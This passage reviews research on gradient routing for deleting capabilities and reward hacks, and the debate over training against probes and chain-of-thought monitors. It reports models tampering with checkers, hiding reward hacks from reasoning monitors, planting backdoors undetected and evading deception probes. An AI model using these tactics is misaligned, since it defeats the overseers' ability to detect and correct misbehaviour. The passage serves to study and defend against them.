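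Some concepts are also much easier to label than others. Cloud and colleagues routed each token in their language models without considering the surrounding words, and a word like "California" is easy to find. No particular word marks a deceptive answer, so routing deception would require a detector that classifies whole passages, and its mistakes would affect what each part of the network learned.

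## Does deleting the routed part remove the capability?

If gradient routing worked perfectly, deleting the routed part would leave the same model as training on data with every unwanted example removed. Researchers therefore compare routed models with models trained on filtered data. They also briefly retrain the routed model on the deleted subject, because a model that only suppresses its knowledge recovers it faster than a model without that knowledge can learn it.

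### Forgetting forests

Cloud and colleagues first tested removal on a 28-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. They wanted it to do badly on stories containing words such as "forest", "tree" or "woodland". These stories made up 20% of the data. Their procedure, called Expand, Route, Ablate, adds extra neurons to some layers and trains the whole model from scratch. On selected words in the forest stories, the original neurons learn at a reduced or negative rate, so most of the learning happens in the extra neurons. The procedure then deletes the extra neurons, and a few training steps on other stories repair some of the damage.

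When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the method most robust to retraining on 64 forest stories. The researchers also tested representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which corrupts a finished model's activations on unwanted text. RMU raised the loss on forest stories the most at first, but retraining undid most of the effect. Routing resisted retraining only about as well as RMU, after allowing for the general damage that routing did to the model.

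When some labels were missing, routing worked better than filtering both before and after retraining, as expected if absorption occurs. But routing also increased the loss on the other stories, and the increase was larger when more text was routed.

Cloud and colleagues then routed 20 virology-related words, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on biology texts from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The increase was larger on biology only after further training, with 32 steps on ordinary text and up to 20 steps on two of the biology texts. The loss was then 0.03 above its original level on ordinary text and 0.18 above it on biology.

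The increase on biology was almost as large (0.17) when the researchers left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than those words. But the loss of knowledge was small, because an increase of 0.18 means the model gives the correct next word about 17% less probability, on a geometric average. An attack that uses only two texts is also weak.

### Removing Spanish with missing labels

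Shilov and colleagues call their version of routing Selective Gradient Masking. In their experiment with bilingual stories, they reserved 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between words, for Spanish.

They hid the labels of a growing share of the Spanish stories and compared routing with filtering. Filtering got worse quickly once a few Spanish stories slipped through, while routing got worse slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model was nearly as bad at Spanish as a model that had never seen any. It was also slightly worse at English than the filtered model, at about the level that model had reached 80% of the way through training.

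The researchers also varied how often the labels wrongly marked English as Spanish. When the labels missed some Spanish, routing removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did at most of these error rates. Routing nearly always left the model worse at English than filtering did.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Labelling errors in a synthetic test are random, but real labels tend to be wrong about particular kinds of text. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using the topics Wikipedia's own classifier assigns to articles. Each article got a single topic, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain a lot of biology.

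They compared routing with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they estimated how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The table gives this as a share of a full training run, so 100% means the model is as good as one trained normally on everything. The last column shows how much biology text it took to retrain each model to the ordinary model's level.

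| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% | 92 million tokens |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 1% | 62% | 95% | 92 million tokens |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general subjects because they spent the time saved on biology reading other articles.

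The retraining result is the strongest evidence that routing removed knowledge instead of hiding it. Restoring the routed model took about two thirds as many tokens as the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the whole dataset, while a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million.

The routed model may have been this robust partly because it was worse in general. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped the filtered runs early, when they matched the routed model on general subjects, and retrained those versions too. The routed model then took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. The routed model's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

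Whether routing was worthwhile here depends on how much the last few percent of biology matter. The weak filter had already removed most of the biology and kept far more medicine and chemistry than routing did. Shilov and colleagues argue that a much larger model could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses. If so, the difference between 5% and 1% might be important. They got similar results when they removed military history instead of biology.

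The complete model, before deletion, had also barely learned biology, reaching only the level that an ordinary model would reach with 15% of the computation. This is a problem for developers who might want to give the complete model to trusted biologists and the reduced one to everybody else. Letting biology text update more of the network raised the 15% to 70%, but after deletion that version was still at 12%, higher than either filtered model.

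### Modules that can be switched on and off

Roland and colleagues, at AE Studio and Anthropic, designed Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) for this kind of access control. A developer can switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it out for other users. During training on ordinary text, the method sometimes switches on a random module to keep the shared core from depending on the modules or being disrupted by them.

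The compute ratio measures a model's performance by how far through training an ordinary model was when it first reached the same loss. A ratio of 0.5 means the model is as good as the ordinary one was halfway through training.

Their first test used a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. They compared this model with five others trained on filtered data, one for each of the four topics and one for none of them. They also tried two methods that need less compute. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a filtered model and trains a small, removable set of parameters for each topic. MaxEnt takes a model trained on everything and trains it to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics. For the last column, they retrained every model on 128 stories from each deleted topic.

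| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering in every column. Even the filtered models have high ratios for removed topics, because the other stories also contain most of what a model needs to write about aliens, such as grammar and common words. One test story began with a boy hearing a strange whirring sound before dawn. With the alien module on, the model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. Without the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

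In a second, more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Training five filtered models took five times as much computation as GRAM. Retraining reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, but GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did.

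LoRA did just as well in this test, which weakens the case for routing. If a developer has complete labels and wants to add one subject at a time, training on filtered data and adding an adapter for each subject seems to work equally well. GRAM did better when the researchers combined subjects. With all four modules on, it was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with more than one module at a time. Switching on all four LoRA adapters made the model worse at everything. Because a developer can switch on any combination of GRAM's four modules, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

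GRAM also removed capabilities better than filtering or LoRA when labels were missing. When the researchers hid half the labels from 400-million-parameter models, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, it was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. To get these results, the researchers had to shrink each module from 10% of the width of the ordinary layer to 1.25%. They hid labels without regard to content, but a real classifier's errors would depend on the text. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

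### Do the results hold in larger models?

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using larger datasets for the larger models. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, the performance gap between kept and removed subjects widened, and a fixed amount of retraining text restored less of the removed capability. The researchers suspect that small models get most of their skill on any subject from general language, while large ones also learn specialised facts that they can't learn from other text.

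This trend is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. According to the researchers' blog post about the work, larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. If the danger depends on what a model can do, rather than on how far it falls short of a model trained on everything, a wider gap doesn't necessarily make the larger model safer.

The 5-billion-parameter result also calls for caution, partly because the researchers trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. GRAM also did unexpectedly well on the kept subject at 5 billion parameters, which they traced to a change in how the program combined gradients from small batches before each update. In a test at 200 million parameters, the same change raised GRAM's ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely affected its ratio on removed subjects.

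Roland and colleagues describe the research as preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. The researchers also don't know what happens to the separation when developers later train the model to follow instructions, a step every commercial chatbot requires.

### Two goals in a grid

In reinforcement learning, engineers may want to delete a behaviour instead of a body of knowledge. Cloud and colleagues ran an early test of this in a grid world of 25 squares, where an agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost. An episode ended when the agent reached either target or had taken 32 steps.

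With only the diamond expert running, the agent still showed some preference for diamonds when the researchers could identify only 1% of the squares. An agent trained only on the labelled episodes failed to learn, however long it trained. Those episodes were a misleading sample, because the agent could see which squares were under observation. Having fewer episodes was not the only reason for the failure, since an agent trained on the same number of episodes, drawn at random and all labelled, eventually learned the task.

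Deletion was unusually easy in the grid because either expert could steer the agent by itself. Removing one still left a sensible policy. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that this won't be true in general. For example, a language model that cheats on a programming task uses much of the same knowledge it would need to solve the task honestly.

### Removing reward hacks

Ward and colleagues' method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), adds two sets of neurons to a frozen pretrained model. Training on flagged answers updates only one of these sets, which the researchers delete afterward.

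On the arithmetic puzzles, Qwen3-8B trained with a penalty had learned to tamper with the checker undetected in about 26% of answers. After GRAFT and deletion, the model tampered in 1.6% of answers, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. It also solved more puzzles honestly than before, by 16 percentage points according to the paper's text and 19 according to one of its tables. A control model with the same two sets of neurons but no routing solved about as many but still cheated in 22% of answers after deletion, so the difference in cheating came from the routing.

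The model had also begun to cheat on other programming problems, and deletion reversed this too. On one set of problems, it cheated 40% of the time before deletion and 10% afterwards, close to the original model's 12%.

Simpler methods sometimes did as well as GRAFT. When cheating was possible on only half the puzzles, inoculation prompting, in which prompts request cheating during training but not afterward, matched GRAFT on both honesty and puzzle-solving.

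### How much do the anchor samples contribute?

GRAFT includes some training with the deletable neurons switched off, so that the model gets direct practice in its final form. Ward and colleagues call the examples used for this anchor samples. For the arithmetic puzzles, the anchor samples were separate programming problems on which the model could not cheat, and they made little difference. The model solved 79.2% of the puzzles and cheated on 1.6% when trained with them, compared with 77.8% and 0.4% without them.

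Anchor samples mattered much more in six small tasks with a 135-million-parameter model. Without them, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two tasks and below the original model's level in another. Training with anchor samples also included a penalty for flagged answers, which may explain part of the improvement.

Ward and colleagues tried to separate the two by using only prompts on which cheating earned no reward. The final model then didn't cheat at all, even with 16 routed samples for every anchor sample. A penalty failed to eliminate cheating in five of the six tasks, even when half the samples came from such prompts. But the researchers could not rule out that the model had improved at the intended tasks only because of those samples. The evidence that routing prevents cheating is therefore stronger than the evidence that a model can learn the intended task while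 it is cheating.

Models trained with GRAFT cheated less than models trained with the penalty in all these comparisons, including those where the monitor flagged only a tenth of the cheating it could recognise, but they were often worse at the intended task. In one version of a sorting task, the model always copied the list instead of sorting it, so there were no honest answers to reinforce. GRAFT could not fix this because it leaves the reward unchanged, while a penalty did slightly better.

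The choice of monitor could also make the method fail. In an addition task with the same bonus for padding words as the colour questions, the monitor flagged only "indeed". When the monitor instead flagged every padding word except "indeed", the model still padded about 60% of its answers after deletion.

### Learning from examples that include cheating

Ward and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B to imitate stronger models on long programming tasks. Half the examples contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, sometimes instructing it to find a way around the intended solution.

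With that instruction, the model never cheated after deletion, and it solved as many tasks honestly as a model trained on perfectly filtered examples. The filtered model and the original model each cheated on roughly 30% of tasks, and the model without routing cheated on about 80%. Without the instruction, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the model without routing solved more tasks than the GRAFT model did. Each result comes from one training run.

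It's surprising that GRAFT beat perfect filtering, since deletion is supposed to produce a model that never learned from the cheating examples. The filtered model never learned from them, yet it still cheated when told to. GRAFT can't have erased what the original model already knew about cheating, because that model's parameters were frozen throughout. It must have changed how readily the model acts on that knowledge. This is useful for preventing a bad habit, but it offers less protection than removing the knowledge would. Ward and colleagues add that ignoring an instruction to cheat may be undesirable in practice, because the model is not doing what the user asked.

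### When capabilities overlap

Dangerous and useful knowledge often overlap. Much of what a person needs to know to make a vaccine would also help them make a biological weapon, so it may not be possible to remove all of the dangerous knowledge and keep all of the useful knowledge.

Roland and colleagues measured part of this trade-off in the children's stories by changing how often text on a sensitive topic could update the shared core. When that text never updated the core, the compute ratio was 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When it always did, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89, and a little retraining raised the ratio on removed topics to 0.97. They conclude that no method may be able to separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

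Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm another, but they think routing could make this trade-off less severe. If engineers filter out only texts about weapons, a model might use general biology to work out what was removed, but filtering out all biology would make the model useless to biologists. Routing might isolate a narrower set of abilities than either filter. On Wikipedia, it kept more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter and less biology than the weak one, which gives this idea some support.

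These removal experiments all measured how well the model predicts text, not whether a person could use it to do something dangerous. Shilov and colleagues explain that their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. A low compute ratio on virology papers probably means that a model is less helpful with virology, but nobody has shown how low the ratio must be to prevent serious misuse.

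### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it. In the tests on real scientific text, Roland and colleagues used about 0.5 million tokens per subject, or 1.3% of what the 800-million-parameter model had originally seen. They expect that an attacker with more resources could partly restore the knowledge, even in a filtered model. Deletion makes the attack harder, but a company that publishes its model's parameters can't prevent anyone from trying.

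Users can also put the missing information in the prompt. Filtered models are vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect routed ones to be as well, because deletion leaves their general ability to read and reason intact. A model that can search the web could also find some of the information. Shilov and colleagues therefore present routing as one of several layers of protection. Refusals and prompt filters would still be needed, although the model would contain less of the dangerous knowledge.

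### Deciding what to remove before training

To route knowledge learned in pretraining, engineers have to choose the subjects, label the text and set the size of each module before training starts. If they later discover that another subject is dangerous, they have to train again to route it. RMU and MaxEnt work on finished models, which is a large practical advantage even though retraining easily reverses them. LoRA has the same limitation as routing, because its base model must never have seen the sensitive text.

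GRAFT needs less foresight because it adds its neurons to a pretrained model, so engineers only need a monitor before reinforcement learning begins. But they can't directly check whether deleting those neurons also removes kinds of cheating they don't know about.

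## Should interpretability tools be used in training or kept for checking?

Developers need evidence that a model is safe before they release it, and tools that read its activations could provide evidence missing from its answers. Using the same tools in training might make the model safer, but they might then stop working as a check. Safety researchers have disagreed about this trade-off for years, and the debate intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire published a plan to build training around interpretability.

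### The case for a ban

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to using interpretability tools in training, writing that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." A penalty based on a detector's reading favours bad reasoning that the detector can't pick up as much as it favours better reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz popularised the objection in March 2025 under the name "the most forbidden technique". His rule is that developers may train on a model's final output but never on how the model produced it, because they need that information to tell when the model is misbehaving.

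Even some defenders of the technique accept most of this. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both writers and agrees that the straightforward version is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. He allows an exception for tools thorough enough to detect every bad thought, but he thinks we are unlikely to get them.

The main argument for banning interpretability tools from training is that training on them weakens the evidence they provide. If nobody has trained a model on a lie detector, passing the detector suggests that the model is honest, because most dishonest models would fail. After such training, evasive models pass too, so a pass does little to distinguish them from honest ones, and the developer sees the best results when the remaining faults are hardest to find.

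*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from April 2026, reproduces another argument, by the safety researcher Bronson Schoen. A model's activations produce its written reasoning, and the reasoning leads to its behaviour. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning, and those who train on reasoning can still check the activations. But if developers train on the activations and the bad behaviour stops, they have no earlier stage to check.

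Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour. He thinks the companies should instead have to show that the technique is safe. A simple ban would be easier to enforce than a rule with conditions, because a company in a hurry can persuade itself that it has met the conditions.

The argument is hard to limit to internals, though. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, applies it to ordinary training on human ratings, which also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. Few developers would give up training on outputs, so supporters of a ban on training on internals have to explain why internals are different. Their best answer is that some source of evidence must be kept out of training, and internals are the obvious candidate.

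### What happened when developers trained on written reasoning

The most direct evidence for a ban comes from models' written reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often have a second model read this text for signs of cheating, and they can also use its assessment as a reward.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 on coding tasks in which a model could pass the tests without writing a working program. They penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged as reward hacking. The model learned to keep cheating without making it obvious in the reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* includes a qualification from a reader, Josh Levy. Baker and colleagues had deliberately hidden the model's actions, including its code edits, from the monitor to study the pressure on reasoning alone, so the model only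 had to change its wording to avoid the penalty. A monitor that also saw the edits might have made an honest solution easier than a disguised hack.

Google has since found the same pattern in a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's safety work on a new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and the safety report includes this run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

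These percentages measure different things. If the 26% increase roughly reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to about 46 and openly discussed hacks falling only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then come from milder wording rather than from fewer openly discussed hacks. Hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

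Google's stated policy, quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is to avoid training against its monitors. Engineers may still use what the monitors find to repair faulty training environments. Mowshowitz thinks companies that follow such policies have not put enough pressure on models' written reasoning to do much damage. But he thinks this reasoning is getting harder to monitor for other reasons, which may include indirect pressure from the rest of training.

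Not every experiment with written reasoning supports a complete ban. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes one in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant backdoors in code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor was given only the code, the model used its reasoning to design more sophisticated backdoors. When the monitor was also given the reasoning, the model argued in its reasoning that the backdoor was harmless. With both monitors in use, the model could not use its reasoning to plant backdoors more successfully without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning. Monitors that miss different things may therefore be hard to evade together, even for a model rewarded for trying.

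Kaufmann and colleagues offer a way to predict when training will make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the reasoning, then check whether the two conflict. If cheating raises the output reward and admitting to it lowers the reasoning reward, a model can score well on both by cheating without admitting it. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, although models also had difficulty maximising those rewards. They predict no harm from rewarding something unrelated to the output reward, which might include clear wording. The OpenAI and Google results both involved a conflict of this kind, so they are strong evidence against penalising admissions of cheating while cheating is still rewarded, but weaker evidence against every use of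 written reasoning in training.

### How far does this apply to probes?

If a model's written reasoning no longer mentions its cheating, a monitor that reads only that reasoning has no evidence of it, and retraining the monitor won't help. But the model computes its answer from its activations, so if the answer depends on a concept, the activations must contain some trace of it. Engineers can look for that trace by fitting a new probe or trying another layer. In the language-model experiments described earlier, new linear probes usually worked even when the original probe had failed.

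Engineers can also keep probes out of training more easily than text monitors, because they can fit a separate probe on different examples or at a different layer and use it only for checking. They lose less if a probe stops working, since people read written reasoning but can't read raw activations.

But training on a probe's score can also change what a model writes. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that some models evaded a deception probe through changes in their activations, while others learned to write deceptive text that the probe didn't flag. For example, a model that learned to write such text might describe a hack as a sensible engineering decision. The same text could also fool a new probe or a human reader. If a kind of misbehaviour first appears during training, engineers also have no labels for refitting a probe to detect it, and this is the kind they would most want a tool kept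 out of training to find.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the reward-hacking study by Wong and colleagues, worries most about methods that keep refitting a probe during training. In a passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he argues that a model might evade a frozen probe but remain readable to a new one, whereas constant refitting might remove every representation that a probe can easily read. Unfortunately, he adds, refitting would probably also make the training more effective. Experiments so far partly support him. Libon and colleagues needed an updated probe to make their models less harmful, but the loss of linear readability that Nanda fears has appeared clearly only in small simulations, not in language models.

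### The case for training from the inside

Developers who don't use a model's internals in training have to train the model, test it, change the data and try again. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that this is a poor way to control what a model learns, because any set of examples teaches more than its makers intended. Emergent misalignment is one example. In reinforcement learning, engineers can't read the data in advance because the model produces it during training.

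Goodfire's alternative is to inspect what each example would teach and then accept only part of it. Suppose the training text solves arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's activations into features, each with a direction d and a strength f at every token. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, the program computes

average over tokens of f · ⟨d, g⟩

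for each feature. This estimates how strongly the example acts on that feature. In Goodfire's illustration, the list includes arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". An engineer could keep the arithmetic and reject the rest. In the longer term, a language model with a written set of principles might make this choice for every example.

Goodfire accepts that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails if the data still reward pirate speech, because the model learns another way to produce it. The company therefore wants methods that leave the model a good way to fit the data without the unwanted trait. It cites preventative steering, concept ablation and gradient routing as inspirations. It also says that its current techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours, so the control it describes is mostly an ambition.

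Nanda makes a more general argument for research on internals. Every method of training a model to behave well relies on an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow measures based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Some requirements may even be easier to state in terms of internals. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. The developer can't tell from the model's outputs during the test, because a model that behaves well only when observed would give the same answers as a good one.

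This is a strong reason to want internal measures, but it doesn't settle whether to train on them. A probe for test recognition is valuable because it detects something that isn't visible in the outputs. If training teaches the model to evade that probe, the developer loses the only measure that distinguished the two models. Selecting parts of the gradient has a similar weakness, since any part that the tools have missed or mislabelled still shapes the model.

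Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run on every example, so sparse autoencoders are a natural choice. A final test happens only once and can use far more compute. It could use models that answer questions about another model's activations, or automated agents that investigate a model for a long time. Goodfire concedes that this separation is limited because the most successful tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts. If training produced a model that broke those assumptions, both sets of tools could fail.

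### Keeping the reward away from what the tool reads

Byrnes, who studies AI systems modelled on the brain, accepts training on internals only if the reward can't reshape the beliefs that the tool reads. His example is compassion. People can feel distress when they learn that a friend far away is suffering, even though they don't see or hear it happen. Byrnes infers that some innate brain system responds to a learned belief about the friend and turns it into a reward. In his terms, that system is an interpretability tool inside a training loop.

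He argues that this works because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. In a simplified version, an activation b represents a thought, such as a plan to tell a lie. The desire for that plan is a score, ⟨w, b⟩, where w is a list of learned weights. Errors in prediction change the parameters that produce b, while rewards change only w. A lie detector that reads b and lowers the reward can therefore teach the system to dislike lying, but it can't directly teach the system to represent a lie as something else. The representation also stays accurate because the system needs to know that a statement is false to predict what will happen when someone checks it.

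In a language model, the same parameters represent the situation and determine the response, so a penalty can change both. This is why Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models while defending research on a different kind of system.

Byrnes weakened his claim soon after publishing it. Suppose the system already has two plans for deceiving someone, and the detector detects only one of them. If the system tries the other, it escapes the penalty, and the reward makes that plan more likely next time. The system might also move gradually towards such a plan if partial versions of it were rewarded. The separation stops the reward from directly creating an undetectable plan, but the reward can still favour one that already exists. Byrnes also accepts that human compassion often fails in practice and that his approach may not work at all.

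Similarly, training can't change the activations that Prasad and colleagues' probes read from the frozen copy, but it can favour any text that the copy misjudges. A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested coming closer to his design with gradient routing, so that rewards from interpretability tools update only the parameters responsible for desires. The reader noted that a language model may not have such parameters, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable. The method would also work only if desires stayed out of the parameters that represent beliefs, but networks often share parameters between tasks.

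### Discarding bad models or training them

A developer can use a detector as a filter, discarding any model that fails, or as a training target, and the results can be very different. Suppose a company trains 100 models, 20 of which are bad, and its detector catches 90% of the bad ones. If the company uses the detector as a filter, it discards 18 bad models and 2 remain.

Now suppose the company trains all 20 bad models against the detector, which reforms half of them and teaches the other half to evade it. Training has cut the number of bad models from 20 to 10, but all 10 pass the detector, five times as many as under filtering. A second detector that also catches 90% of bad models would find 9 of the 10 if its failures were independent of the first one's, but it might find none if it tended to miss the same models.

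| Use of the first detector | Bad models that pass | After an independent second detector | After a second detector with the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard flagged models | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Train against the score | 10 | 1 | 10 |

If the detector catches a share d of the 20 bad models and training reforms a share r of them, filtering lets through 20 × (1 − d) and training lets through 20 × (1 − r). Training lets fewer through only if r is larger than d. With a 90% detector, it would have to reform more than 18 of the 20. With a less accurate detector, it could reform fewer and still do better than filtering, but Cundy and Gleave found that it was the less accurate lie detectors that models learned to evade, so r is likely to fall along with d.

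*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a similar comparison by Matt MacDermott, with a more pessimistic starting point. In his example, 90% of training ideas produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but models can easily learn to get round it. If developers add the test to the loss, every model passes and only about 10% are aligned. If they instead use it to filter the models from 100 ideas, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so about half of the models that pass are aligned.

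However, filtering can require many training runs. In MacDermott's invented example, only 18 of 100 models pass, so a developer would need between five and six complete runs, on average, to get one that passes. That may be practical for a short final stage of training but not for a whole frontier model. Filtering also can't produce a good model if there are none to choose from. If all 100 models in the example were bad, the detector would pass 10 bad ones and no good ones, while training that reformed half would produce 50 good ones. This matters for reward hacking, since almost every run in some of the experiments ended in cheating.

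Developers also have options between discarding a model and penalising it. They can use the detector to find a flaw in a training environment, fix it and train again. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also suggests having a language model describe the misbehaviour, turning the description into a general principle, and training the original model to follow that principle. Both methods should give the model less information about the detector than a penalty on each flagged response. How much less is unclear, because the detector still determines which faults the developers correct.

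### Training with a test held back

Many researchers now hold a position between a complete ban and Goodfire's programme. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that developers should reserve at least one good test of what a model is really thinking, and not train on that test or anything similar to it. He thinks written reasoning is the best candidate. On this view, developers can train on a probe as long as they keep a different kind of test out of training.

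Those who would allow probes in training on this basis set further conditions. No gradient should pass through the probe, and a frozen copy of the model can supply the activations. Penalties for misbehaviour and for drifting from the original model should be strong enough to discourage evasion. The task should offer an honest way to earn the reward, and developers should have evidence that tests held out of training still work afterwards. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because training can make a test less reliable even when the test isn't used in it.

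### What the disagreement comes down to

Much of the dispute is about whether detectors fail independently. Schoen argues that a developer needs a detector that played no part in training, and good reason to believe that training has not compromised it. Nanda replies that interpretability includes many techniques, so if training defeats linear probes, non-linear probes or probes for other concepts may still work. The evidence is mixed. New probes have usually still worked after training, but when a model learned to fool one language-model judge in the study by Wong and colleagues, three other judges lost most of the same accuracy. Early experiments in 2026 also found that training against a language-model judge sometimes weakened deception probes, and vice versa. Before relying on a second detector, engineers could train a small model to evade the first and check how many of its bad answers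 the second still catches, though the result might not hold for a larger model.

The sides also differ on how easily a model can find an honest way to earn its reward. This largely determines r, the share of bad models that training reforms. A model that can already solve a puzzle may need only a little training to stop cheating, but one that can't solve it has no honest way to earn the reward. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is fairly optimistic because its author regards current models as mostly aligned, so a little training should usually be enough. Even so, the author is more willing to train away careless work and reward hacking than scheming. If a developer catches a model scheming, the essay recommends not deploying it. This seems sensible, since a scheming model is the most likely to respond to a penalty by hiding its behavior better.

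People also disagree about who should keep the unused test and whether they can resist using it. A developer that changes its training and retries after each failed test is slowly training on the test, even if the score never enters a loss. Suppose every attempt produces a bad model and the test misses 10% of them. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Keeping a test separate therefore requires limiting how often the developer can consult it, as well as what goes into the loss.

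Nanda and Schoen differ on how much it would matter to lose such a test. Nanda thinks that interpretability has yet to prove itself as a way of auditing models, apart from probes that detect misuse, so a ban would give up promising research to protect a test that may never work well. Schoen worries that a company will adopt a profitable technique before anyone has built a replacement for the test that the technique damages. Such tests can arrive late, as happened with written reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its reasoning better than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet. An outside evaluator could keep a test out of training more credibly than the company that wants to release the model, but to test internals it would need access to the model's activations as well as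 its answers.
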